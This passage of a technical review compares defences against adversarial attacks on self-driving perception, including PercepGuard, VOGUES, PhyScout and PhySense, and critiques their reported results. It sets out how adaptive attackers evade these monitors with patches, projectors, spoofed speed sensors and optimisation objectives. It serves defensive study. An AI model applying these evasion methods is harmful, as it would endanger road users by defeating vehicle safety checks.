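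The most direct approach measures the error in the predicted image. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses this error to detect events that make the next frames unpredictable, such as a swerve or a side collision. The error stays low during slow events, such as a car ahead drifting dangerously close, because each frame follows smoothly from the last. For these events, the system adds a second detector that relies on how rare the scene is.

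World models can also compare predictions in their compressed internal state. At each step, DreamerV3, for example, forms one estimate p of this state from its history alone and another, q, that also uses the new observation. The "surprise" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, KL(q‖p). In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise rises with the amount of noise in the sensor data. In a driving simulator, they used it to identify and drop sensors whose data made the surprise high. The method kept performance up under glare, occlusion, delay and other faults, but the tests always left at least one sensor unaffected.

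High error can also just mean that the scene is unfamiliar. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) scored driving clips by how badly a model predicted hidden parts of them, to find clips worth a human's attention. When most of the interesting clips came from different datasets than the routine ones, average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When all clips came from nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance. The score had mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. The second test had only 83 clips, and the model filled in masked regions instead of predicting future frames, so the result may not hold for other designs. But an attack detector could easily have the same problem, since a new city or a different camera might raise the error more than a sticker on a sign.

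*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares actions, as visual foresight does. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the vehicle should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the vehicle did. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step caught 54% and wrongly flagged 7%.

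A world model is a poor check if the vehicle also uses it to plan its path. In the systems that *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks, a video world model predicts the future from past camera frames and passes its internal representation to the path planner. If that representation is corrupted, the planner acts on a false prediction, and a monitor that uses the same representation has no independent prediction to compare it with. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, call the general problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified as safe.

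### When the attack is already in the history

All of the next-frame predictors start from recent observations, so an attack that has been running for a while becomes part of the prediction. A simple case shows how completely it can disappear. Let x(t) be the true horizontal position of a car's box, a(t) the shift that an attack adds, and y(t) = x(t) + a(t) the position the detector reports. A check that assumes constant velocity predicts y′(t) = 2y(t−1) − y(t−2), and its residual is

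y(t) − y′(t) = [x(t) − 2x(t−1) + x(t−2)] + [a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)]

The first bracket is the ordinary prediction error, which is present even without an attack. The second is the attack's entire contribution, which is zero whenever a(t) is constant or changes at a constant rate.

| Attack on the box's position | What the attack adds to the residual |
|---|---|
| 30-pixel shift that starts while the car is in view | 30 pixels in each of the first two frames, then 0 |
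| 30-pixel shift present from the first frame | 0 throughout |
| Drift of 1 pixel per frame | 1 pixel in the first frame, then 0 |
| 30-pixel shift in every second frame | 60 pixels in almost every frame |

After 30 frames, the drifting attack has moved the box as far as the sudden one, but its residual never exceeds one pixel. A Kalman filter or a neural network uses a longer history, which spreads the initial error over more frames, but the prediction should still come to include a steady shift. The error is large only when the attack begins, ends or fluctuates.

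Suppose a vehicle with a camera running at 20 frames per second approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and a sticker on the sign hides it from the detector until the vehicle is 8 metres away. Without the sticker, the detector would find the sign from 25 metres.

| Distance to the sign | Frames | Prediction from history | Detector's output | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 25 m | 30 | No sign | No sign (too far away) | 0 |
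| 25 to 8 m | 25 | No sign | No sign (the sticker works) | 0 |
| 8 m | 1 | No sign | Sign | 1 |

The only error comes 8 metres from the sign, which is too late because the vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop. The error also looks the same as the one produced when a sign comes into view from behind a parked truck, so an alarm based on it would also go off in ordinary traffic. The same holds for a sticker that changes the sign's class from the first detection onwards.

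You et al. say that 3D-TC2 would fail when an adversarial object on the road stays hidden as the vehicle approaches. They expect it to detect hiding attacks only when the object disappears abruptly.

Visual foresight could do slightly better, because its predictor must redraw the sticker. If the redrawn sticker still fools the policy, the policy chooses the same wrong action on both frames and D is close to zero. If the predictor blurs the sticker enough to destroy its effect, the two actions differ and the check detects the attack. The predictor may well blur out faint perturbations like those in the Atari tests, and Lin and colleagues did observe a high D throughout attacks lasting 200 frames. A printed patch that works throughout the approach is much more likely to survive the prediction. Better predictors probably make such attacks harder to detect, although they reduce the error in normal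 driving.

An attacker can also target the predictor itself. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) attacked four world models and could make all four represent a false current state. Three were also vulnerable to attacks on their predicted dynamics, while the fourth resisted because its dynamics predictor receives no direct observations. These were not driving tests. To evade a consistency check, an attacker has to make the prediction match the false observation, because a prediction that is wrong in some other way would still trigger the check. Against Cosmos 3, a large general-purpose model, the attacks easily pushed predictions away from the truth but had trouble pushing them to a chosen target.

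An attacker who controls the images can make them consistent with earlier ones. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image generator to produce false observations that fit the agent's past ones. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) includes statistical detectability in its definition of an attack, so the attacker also aims to leave little for a detector to find.

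Defenders could try to keep the attack out of the history. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting a fake object's points as soon as ADoPT detects it, so that the fake looks new again in the next scan. Similarly, when an agent has only one sensor, the method of Zollicoffer and colleagues rejects a badly corrupted observation and continues from the model's predicted state. Both remedies require detecting the attack when it starts, so neither helps with a patch present from the first frame. Deletion also makes false alarms much more dangerous. If ADoPT misclassified a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van as fake and deleted the points, the pedestrian would have no history in the next scan either, and the check could keep deleting the pedestrian's points.

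The alternative is a reference that doesn't come from the recent past. The 2021 Pong study proposed a detector of this kind, AD³, which records how often each action follows another in clean games before deployment. During play it measures how far the current sequence departs from that record. It detected all five attacks in Pong without error, including those that defeated visual foresight. It did less well in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had collected enough actions. An attacker could also evade it by attacking only at a few crucial moments. Driving would be harder still, since the normal sequence of actions depends on the road and the traffic.

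Reconstruction error also doesn't use recent frames. A network trained on normal images compresses and rebuilds each frame, and the error shows how much the frame differs from the training data. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small physical car and found that this error alone captured most of the problems they introduced, including steering faults and processing delays as well as darkness and blur. All of these eventually affect the whole image. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels covers less than 0.2% of a high-definition frame, so it would barely change an error averaged over all the pixels.

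## PercepGuard: does the object move like its label?

Next-frame prediction misses a patch that works from the moment an object comes into view, but the wrong label may still not fit the way the object moves. If the detector labels the car ahead as a person, that "person" is wider than tall, stays in the middle of the lane and travels at 30 mph. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues published in 2023, detects this kind of mismatch. It compares an object's movement with how each class of object moved in its training videos, which an attacker can't change by starting the attack early.

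### Classifying an object from its boxes

For each object, the detector outputs a class c and the tracker outputs a sequence of bounding boxes. PercepGuard uses a second network to predict a class c′ from the boxes, without any pixels. If c and c′ differ, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

The second network is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier items. Man and colleagues used a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), with 50 memory units. Each box is a vector b = (x, y, h, w), which holds its centre, height and width, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Whenever a new box arrives for a track, PercepGuard goes through three steps:

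1. It updates the memory: g(t) = R(b(t), g(t−1)), where R is the recurrent layer.
2. A final layer turns g(t) into a confidence for each class, and the class with the highest confidence becomes c′.
3. If the track has at least τ frames and c′ ≠ c, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

For a car that the detector labels as a person, the confidences might be 78% for "car", 5% for "person" and 1% for "bicycle", with the rest spread over other classes. Then c′ is "car" and c is "person", so PercepGuard raises an alarm. It stores only the latest g, so each new frame needs one small update. PercepGuard works on the perception system's output, so it does not matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a projector or a light shone into the lens.

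The boxes contain a lot of information about an object's class. Man and colleagues plotted box positions from BDD100K, a large set of American dashcam videos. Cars cluster in the middle of the image, and people appear at the sides, more often on the right because the camera car drives on the right. Their boxes also move differently. A car that starts in the middle tends to stay there, since it is often the car ahead, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts to the right edge as the camera car approaches.

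The LSTM's accuracy stops improving after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues translate into 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their test videos ran at 5 frames per second, so five frames spanned most of a second. At 30 frames per second, objects move only a sixth as far between frames, and five frames might not be enough to tell a car from a pedestrian by their movement.

### False alarms on real video

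Man and colleagues selected about 5,000 objects from BDD100K in five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. They trained the LSTM on boxes drawn by human labellers and tested it on boxes from YOLOv3. It classified 95% of the tracks correctly, which gives a false alarm rate of 5% per track.

Two features of the test probably make this figure too low. The researchers built the tracks with SORT's overlap rule, but they matched YOLOv3's boxes to human-drawn boxes. A real tracker doesn't have human-drawn boxes, so it sometimes assigns one object's track to another, and the resulting jump could easily make the LSTM misclassify the object. The 5% also appears to count one verdict per track, while the algorithm compares the classes again at every frame and raises an alarm at the first mismatch. A 50-frame track has 46 chances for a false alarm, so the rate per track would be higher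 than 5%.

### Attackers who know about the check

To test PercepGuard against attacks, Man and colleagues computed patches that make YOLOv3 label a car as a person. The attacker minimises

‖Δ‖ + 100 × L₁ + μ × L₂

where Δ is the change to the video. L₁ measures how far the detector is from saying "person": it is the detector's highest confidence in any other class minus its confidence in "person", taken from the frame where the attack works worst. L₂ is the same difference for PercepGuard's LSTM. An attacker who is unaware of PercepGuard sets μ = 0. An adaptive attacker sets μ = 100 and so also tries to make the LSTM say "person".

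The patches were 20, 40 or 60 pixels square, in images of 416 by 416 pixels. A 60-pixel patch covers the entire rear of most cars in the dataset.

| Patch size | Unaware attacker: cars mislabelled | Unaware attacker: attacks detected | Adaptive attacker: cars mislabelled | Adaptive attacker: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 83.5% | 99.6% | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 89.4% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.3% |
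| 60 pixels | 92.9% | 100% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

The unaware attacker changes the label but leaves the box in place, with the proportions of a car, so the LSTM still classifies the object as a car. The adaptive attacker also changes the box. In one example from BDD100K, the optimiser found a pattern that made YOLOv3 output the label "person" and shrink the box to a narrow upright shape, and PercepGuard accepted the false label.

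Changing the shape is enough because the boxes show movement only relative to the camera. When one car follows another at a steady 30 mph, the lead car's box barely moves. A person standing in front of a stationary vehicle produces the same kind of track. The attacker therefore only has to make the box taller than it is wide and doesn't have to move it, which would be hard with a patch that stays on the car.

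Man and colleagues also measured how much a box sequence has to change before the LSTM's output changes. They altered 181 sequences of ten boxes directly, without any images, and searched for the smallest change that worked. In over 87% of cases, the altered boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. That is a large change, but removing half the width of a box 100 pixels wide and 80 high gives an IoU of exactly 0.5 and leaves the box taller than it is wide. A patch that covers the whole rear of a car can sometimes achieve this.

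The 85.7% is best read as an upper limit on how well PercepGuard resists adaptive attackers. Man and colleagues fixed the weights at 100, although they note that an attacker would ideally tune them for each attack, and they ran the optimiser for at most 1,000 steps. *FlyTrap* (2025), a later attack on camera-based target tracking, reduced the released model's detection rate to 2.8%.

### Adding the vehicle's own speed

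The ambiguity between a car followed at 30 mph and a person standing in front of a parked vehicle disappears once the check knows how fast the ego vehicle is moving:

object's speed over the ground = ego vehicle's speed + object's speed relative to it

If the ego vehicle drives at 30 mph and the object ahead stays at the same distance, the object is also moving at 30 mph, so it can't be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. Man and colleagues therefore added two velocities to each box in the LSTM's input: the ego vehicle's own, from its speed sensor, and the object's relative velocity, from lidar or radar. Each velocity has three components, so the LSTM received ten numbers per frame instead of four.

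For these tests, they generated 1,000 videos in the driving simulator Carla and added random noise to the velocities. They kept the 60-pixel patches and the adaptive attacker, and varied which sensors the attacker could falsify.

| What the attacker controls | Cars mislabelled | Attacks detected | Mislabelled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
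| Camera and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Falsifying the lidar adds little because the boxes already contain much of the same information. An object of height H at distance Z has a box of height h = fH/Z, where f is the camera's focal length, so

(rate of change of h) / h = closing speed / Z

If an object's box grows by 10% per second, the vehicle will reach the object in about ten seconds at the current closing speed. A false relative velocity has to agree with this growth, so falsifying it gives the attacker little freedom. The boxes don't directly reveal the ego vehicle's speed, however, so an attacker who can make the speed sensor report a near standstill brings the ambiguity back.

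When the attacker controls all three sensors, PercepGuard detects fewer attacks than it did on BDD100K without velocities. Man and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being more susceptible to attack. The attacker also has more numbers to adjust, and PercepGuard has no unaltered sensor data to check them against. Man and colleagues consider this case extremely difficult in practice, since the attacker would have to synchronise three attacks precisely, and one of them requires a device within a few centimetres of the vehicle's speed sensor.

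Some of the rise from 85.7% to 99.4% may come from the easier dataset rather than from adding speed. The lower figure comes from real video with five classes and the higher one from Carla's simulated video with three (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs), and the paper gives no result for the adaptive attack on Carla without the velocities. The comparison within Carla is stronger evidence for the value of speed. Detection falls by 14 points when the attacker takes over the speed sensor as well as the camera, so the LSTM must be relying heavily on the speed.

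Adding velocities did not reduce false alarms on the simulated videos. The rate was about 8% with or without them, which the researchers attribute to YOLOv3 having been trained on real photographs. The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different set-ups. The set-up that detected 99% of adaptive attacks had a false alarm rate of about 8%.

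### Attacking most of the image

A patch on the car limits how far the attacker can move the box. Man and colleagues removed this limit by simulating a powerful projector that can alter more than half of all pixels, covering everything in view except the sky. On BDD100K, without the velocities, the attack made YOLOv3 mislabel 88.1% of cars, about the same share as the 60-pixel patch. But PercepGuard detected only 42.4% of these attacks, because the attacker could use the pixels around the car to shift the edges of its box.

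The paper gives an attack success rate of 62.7% for this test, which does not follow from its own formula. It defines success as the share of all cars that YOLOv3 mislabels and PercepGuard misses:

success = share mislabelled × (1 − detection rate) = 0.881 × (1 − 0.424) ≈ 51%

If 62.7% were right, PercepGuard would have detected only about 29% of the attacks. Either way, at least half of the cars were mislabelled without an alarm, compared with about 13% for the 60-pixel patch.

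On Carla, where the LSTM also had the velocities, it detected 96.9% of attacks of the same kind. The printed success rate is also wrong there (1.9% instead of 2.8%), but this makes no practical difference. The two datasets again differ in more than the velocities, but the dataset alone can hardly explain a 54-point gap, so speed probably matters even more when the attacker can move the box freely.

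### Road tests and the cost of evasion

Man and colleagues then tested the attack on real vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second car with a dashcam. In other runs, they projected the pattern onto the truck with a portable projector on the second car's dashboard. They drove in a campus parking garage and, at night, on a campus street, because sunlight overwhelms both devices. An attack counted as effective if YOLOv3 gave the wrong label in three consecutive frames. The LSTM, trained on Carla, used the second car's speed, which the dashcam recorded by GPS.

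The researchers displayed ordinary photographs of people and stop signs as well as patches computed to turn "truck" into "person".

| Image displayed | Device | Detector fooled | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of people | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Photographs of people | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Photographs of stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Photographs of stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |
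| Patch, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Monitor | 52.2% | 100% |
| Patch, attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Projector | 27.3% | 100% |
| Patch, adaptive attacker | Monitor | 45.5% | 100% |
| Patch, adaptive attacker | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

The researchers collected 45 attack videos, and PercepGuard detected 43 of them, or 96%. It missed two photographs of people on the monitor, both when the vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. Man and colleagues argue that a human driver would have time to deal with such cases. In a driverless car, a false pedestrian at 2 mph would probably cause a needless stop, a nuisance but not much of a danger.

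The perfect score against adaptive attackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may rest on as few as six attacks. A rate of 45.5% could mean that the patch fooled YOLOv3 in five of eleven attempts, and 20% that it did so in one of five. At five metres, the 40-inch monitor also corresponds to a 20-pixel patch, the size at which PercepGuard detected 98.7% of adaptive attacks in simulation, so the road tests did not include the large patches that sometimes evade it. The tests did show that boxes are harder to control outdoors, since they became less stable when the attacker tried to shape them.

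The road tests also lack a false alarm rate. The nearest figure is from a separate experiment in which Man and colleagues trained the LSTM on Carla and tested it on BDD100K. The LSTM flagged 17% of benign tracks. With 20-pixel patches, it detected 92% of attacks by unaware attackers and 87% of those by adaptive attackers.

The researchers estimated the cost of evasion from the equipment needed to match their simulated attacks. A 60-pixel patch would require a 120-inch outdoor display, which they price at about $40,000 by extrapolating from smaller models. For projectors, they assume that the required brightness grows with the strength of the pattern, the ambient light and the square of the distance. Their own $180, 300-lumen projector produced a tenth of the required strength from two metres at night. They estimate that an attacker three metres away would need a $13,000 projector at night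 and a used $375,000 projector by day.

Man and colleagues' cost estimate for a daytime projector attack looks far too low by their own rule. Daylight is more than a thousand times brighter than the street where they tested, so the attack would need millions of lumens, but the $375,000 projector produces 75,000. A projector attack on PercepGuard in sunlight is therefore probably impossible with any equipment on sale. Their estimate for displays looks too high, because a printed cover for the back of a truck costs far less than a 120-inch screen. A print can't change from frame to frame, so the attacker would have to find one fixed pattern that works throughout the approach. They did not test whether such a pattern could evade PercepGuard.

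### Comparison with checks on single frames

PercepGuard's designers compared it with two defences that examine one frame at a time to find out how much the history of the boxes contributes. The first, from *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), learns which activation values normally occur in each layer of an image classifier, and in each pair of neighbouring layers, and flags an image that produces unusual ones. The second, SCEME, from *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), tests whether an object fits the rest of the scene.

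SCEME builds on Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. A network passes information between all the regions and produces a "context profile" for each, which describes the region and its relation to the others. For every class, SCEME uses that class's profiles to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. A stop sign usually appears near a crossing or a stop line. If an attacker makes the detector label it a speed limit sign, the autoencoder for speed limit signs rebuilds its profile poorly, and SCEME treats the large error as a sign of an attack. In their own tests on everyday photographs, Li and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 in most cases.

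A single frame can't resolve some cases that matter in driving. If the detector reports a person in the middle of the image, SCEME can't distinguish a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting vehicle from a car ahead that the detector has mislabelled. Several frames, together with the ego vehicle's speed, can separate the two cases.

Man and colleagues turned the frame-by-frame verdicts into one verdict per track, using either the share of flagged frames or the length of the longest run of them. PercepGuard did better than NIC in every test, but the comparison was uneven because NIC protects image classifiers and the attacks targeted an object detector. To use NIC, the researchers had to crop each object out of its frame and pass it to a classifier. NIC also failed to detect photographs of people placed over cars, presumably because a photograph of a person activates the classifier normally.

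SCEME was a fairer comparison, and its performance was much closer to PercepGuard's. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers varied its alarm threshold, PercepGuard also balanced detection and false alarms better than SCEME. SCEME's performance varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's stayed about the same. None of the attackers in these comparisons tried to evade either defence, so the results don't show which one is harder to defeat.

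Man and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving the LSTM a sequence of SCEME's region descriptions instead of boxes. This version flagged 3% of benign tracks and detected 98% of 200 attacked ones. However, it loses some of PercepGuard's resistance to attack because the region descriptions come from the pixels, so a patch can change them directly. The researchers did not test this version against an adaptive attacker.

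### Results from other groups

Two later studies used PercepGuard as a baseline for their own defences, and both found that it performed worse than originally reported. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 sequences from BDD100K in which YOLOv3 labels a car as a pedestrian, following the original settings. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, whereas the original detection and false alarm rates would give about 0.97 with equal numbers of benign and attacked tracks. The study's own defence adds small test patterns to the image and checks whether the detector responds to them normally. It scored between 0.81 and 0.83, which the study describes as comparable to PercepGuard.

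*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that PercepGuard detected 86.3% of large-patch attacks on nuScenes and flagged 23.6% of benign samples. Researchers who propose a new defence have little reason to tune an old one carefully, but a change of dataset could also explain much of the gap. Training on Carla and testing on BDD100K had already raised the false alarm rate to 17%. nuScenes also includes data from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and Man and colleagues had warned against training PercepGuard in the United States and using it in the United Kingdom.

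The new defence in that 2026 study classifies each object twice, once from the detector's visual features and once from its position, size, velocity and acceleration. It compares the two lists of class probabilities using the same symmetric divergence that AdvIT uses for action recognition, and if the divergence exceeds a threshold, it replaces the visual label with the motion-based one. It also treats small, rapid shaking of the boxes as evidence of an attack, which is consistent with the unstable boxes in the 2023 road tests.

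Liu, Nie and colleagues report a detection rate of 93.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.1% on nuScenes. An adaptive attacker who optimised against the defence reduced detection to 76.1%. The false alarm rate rose to 12.5% in that test, which is odd because an attacker's patch should not affect benign objects.

### Attacks that PercepGuard can't detect

PercepGuard needs a track to classify. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector, there are no boxes or label to compare. Man and colleagues acknowledge that any check relying on a single type of sensor has this limit, and suggest using lidar to look for objects the camera has missed.

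PercepGuard can also miss a wrong label if the true and false classes move alike. A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still beside the road, so their boxes grow and drift in the same way as the vehicle approaches. An attacker who turns one into the other therefore creates no mismatch between the label and the track. PercepGuard's Carla version puts all traffic signs in one class. Man and colleagues argue that broad classes are enough for safety, which is reasonable for cars, buses and trucks because they pose similar dangers, but not for signs, because confusing two types can send a vehicle through a junction without stopping.

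PercepGuard may catch some appearing attacks. In the road tests, YOLOv3 sometimes detected both the truck and the stop sign displayed on its back, and PercepGuard raised an alarm because real stop signs don't move along the road. But a stop sign projected onto a wall beside the road would move through the image as a real one does, so PercepGuard would have no basis for flagging it.

Attackers can also leave the label unchanged and shift the boxes slightly. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) does this to make a vehicle mispredict where another car is going. The track still looks like a car's and the label is still "car", and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

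Even a correct PercepGuard alarm does not determine how the vehicle should respond. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object, since the alarm may be false and the "person" may be real.

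## VOGUES, PhyScout and PhySense: checking tracks against more evidence

PercepGuard uses only an object's boxes, which an attacker can reshape or remove. It also misses attacks that move a track believably. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) shifted vehicles' boxes 200 pixels sideways, as if the vehicles were changing lanes, and PercepGuard detected none of these attacks. VOGUES and two other defences from 2024 therefore use evidence from the video beyond the boxes.

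### VOGUES: matching parts to boxes

VOGUES targets two attacks on the tracker. Tracker hijacking moves a real object's box to a false position, for example out of the vehicle's lane. Cooling-shrinking suppresses the tracker's output so that objects vanish. In both cases the real object is still in the image, with its wheels or limbs where they belong. VOGUES looks for these parts in five steps:

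1. Separate networks locate each person and vehicle in the frame and crop it out.
2. A pose estimator, a network that finds landmarks on a body or object, marks points such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers.
3. VOGUES draws a box around each set of points and computes its IoU with every tracked box of the same class. An IoU of at least 0.5 counts as a possible match.
4. A matching algorithm tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set of points. If it can't, VOGUES raises an alarm.
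5. If the pairing works, an LSTM trained on normal movement compares the latest points with those in earlier frames and raises an alarm if they don't fit.

If an attack moves a pedestrian's box 200 pixels to the left, the tracked box contains no body parts, and the pedestrian's actual body parts don't match any box. An attacker could project a picture of a person at the false position to supply the missing parts, but the real pedestrian's parts would still be unmatched.

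An attacker could stretch the box of a parked car into the road while keeping all the car's points inside it, so checking only that the points lie inside the box would not be enough. If the box grows from 100 to 250 pixels wide, its IoU with the original falls to 0.4, so step 4 raises an alarm.

Steps 3 and 4 compare parts and boxes within the same frame, so VOGUES can detect a patch that has hidden a pedestrian from the start. It uses earlier frames to steady the detected points and to check their movement with the LSTM. VOGUES can't detect appearing attacks, because a realistic picture of a person has realistic parts. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) call consistency over time "a universal defense" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, which is too strong a claim for VOGUES.

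Muller and colleagues tested four attacks: hijacking, cooling-shrinking, misclassification and hiding. VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of attacks on vehicles, and the rates were the same for all four types. The pedestrian tests used 19,562 images chosen to represent video surveillance, while the vehicle tests used only 197 driving videos. VOGUES did less well in road tests, where it detected 30 of 33 hijacking attacks on vehicles and 33 of 36 misclassification attacks. The attacks it missed typically involved distant vehicles in the dark.

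The false alarm rate was 1.78% on driving samples and 2.98% on surveillance samples. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be right because it is higher than both. The sample sizes imply about 2.3%. The rate is per "sample", which could mean a frame or a whole video. If it means a frame, a 1.78% rate at 20 frames per second would produce almost 1,300 false alarms an hour.

Most false alarms came from the pose estimator, for instance when it found two sets of parts for one person. VOGUES also flagged 20.2% of benign samples on sports images, where the detector often drew one box around a blurred group of spectators. Muller and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in driving because vehicle cameras keep the whole scene in focus, but a dense group at a crossing could plausibly cause the same mismatch.

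On a laptop, VOGUES processed 23 frames per second. Its steps take about 0.07 seconds in total, so it probably works on several frames at once, and each verdict arrives more than one frame late.

### Evading VOGUES

An adaptive attacker has to fool the pose estimator as well as the tracker. Muller and colleagues gave this attacker full knowledge of VOGUES and minimised

‖δ‖₂ + c × [g(x + δ) + Σᵢ |p′ᵢ − pᵢ(x + δ)|]

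where δ is the change to image x, g measures progress on the original attack, pᵢ is the position of each detected part, p′ᵢ is where the attacker wants it, and c is a weight.

The paper reports in one place that evasion takes perturbations 49.9% stronger than an ordinary attack, and in another that it takes perturbations 30 times stronger. The first figure is probably a share of the full pixel range, because the adaptive attack changed each pixel by an average of 127.27 grey levels out of 255, which is 49.9%. The second compares the attack with the faint noise of earlier ones. Without the LSTM, the average change was 21.9%, or about 56 grey levels, so the LSTM more than doubles the change the attacker needs.

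These attacks always succeeded because the researchers ran each one until it did. When the researchers allowed changes only on surfaces that a projector could reach in a simulated street, 85% of the attacks still succeeded. VOGUES detected 10%, and the other 5% failed on their own. This test assumed that the projector had unlimited brightness.

In real-world tests, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker, but the attacks used a projector costing about $200, which was too weak to produce the computed pattern. For a strong enough projector, the researchers give the same prices as the PercepGuard study, and the daytime price is again far too low.

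### PhyScout: image points and the vehicle's motion

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false data into the perception system. It checks whether object positions and image feature points (small, distinctive details that software can find again in the next frame) change as expected from the vehicle's own motion.

The underlying geometry is simple. A stationary point at distance Z ahead and X to the side appears u = fX/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. After the vehicle drives forward by d, the point should appear at

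u′ = fX / (Z − d)

Suppose an attacker projects a pedestrian onto a wall 40 metres away, sized to look like a person of normal height 20 metres away. With f = 1,000, the figure appears 100 pixels from the centre. After the vehicle has driven 6.7 metres, a real pedestrian who started 20 metres away would appear 150 pixels from the centre, but the projected one would appear at 120. The projected figure also grows too slowly, so a real person could produce the same images only by running away from the vehicle at roughly half its speed.

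A comparison like this could catch false objects that VOGUES accepts. It is much less useful against a printed patch on a real car, because the patch is at the car's true distance and its points move correctly. Moving objects are also harder to check, because their own movement shifts the points.

### PhySense: weighing several kinds of evidence

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, work out what each object is from several clues and compare the answer with the detector's label. A network first estimates a 3D box for each object from the camera images. PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence:

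- Size: it compares the box's length, width and height with those of known cars, pedestrians and so on.
- Texture: it samples eight small regions of the object, describes the pattern of light and dark in each, and estimates which class has such a surface.
- Behaviour: a recurrent network processes the object's positions, speeds and accelerations and names a behaviour, such as turning left. Hand-written rules remove physically impossible answers.
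- Relations: other rules decide whether two objects are reacting to each other, for instance because their paths will soon cross. Even if the detector labels a car as a person, the driver behind it still keeps a distance and matches its speed.

PhySense combines these in a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected items together instead of one at a time. Each object is a node in a graph, and a link joins any two objects that seem to interact. For every possible set of labels, the model computes a total:

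total = Σ (size + texture + behaviour scores of each object) + Σ (score of each link)

The score of a link depends on the labels at both ends. Training sets the weights for behaviours and links, and PhySense chooses the labels with the highest total. With made-up numbers, the calculation for a car that carries an adversarial patch and has another car behind it might look like this:

| Evidence | Score if it is a car | Score if it is a person |
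|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Texture, distorted by the patch | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Link to the car following it | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.30 | 1.10 |

The patch makes the texture evidence favour "person", but the combined evidence still favours "car". If the detector labels the object "person", PhySense raises an alarm and can also suggest the right label.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on video sequences of single objects, with YOLOv3 as the detector. They simulated printed and projected patterns, and counted only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly during it. These are the results for large patches, with false alarms counted per sequence:

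| Dataset | Attacks detected | Correct label restored | Benign objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

The same table gives a miss rate of 5.4% on nuScenes, which is inconsistent with a detection rate of 99.7%. Many of the errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which Yu and colleagues reasonably consider less dangerous.

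In the same study, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but wrongly flagged 23.3% of benign objects. One reason was that attacks made the detector lose objects for a few frames. The tracks then seemed to jump, and PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for vehicles.

The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, in scenes with patches, screens and projections on other cars. They processed the recordings with their own perception software, not Tesla's driving system. PhySense restored the correct label slightly less often than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects blocked the view.

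PhySense took an average of 0.037 seconds on a server with a high-end graphics card. Its steps would have taken 0.07 seconds if run one after another.

Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks:

| Attacker's approach | Attacks that evaded PhySense at least once |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the texture and behaviour analysis | 12% |
| Optimise against PhySense's final output | 7% |
| Exploit labels carried over from earlier frames | 0% |

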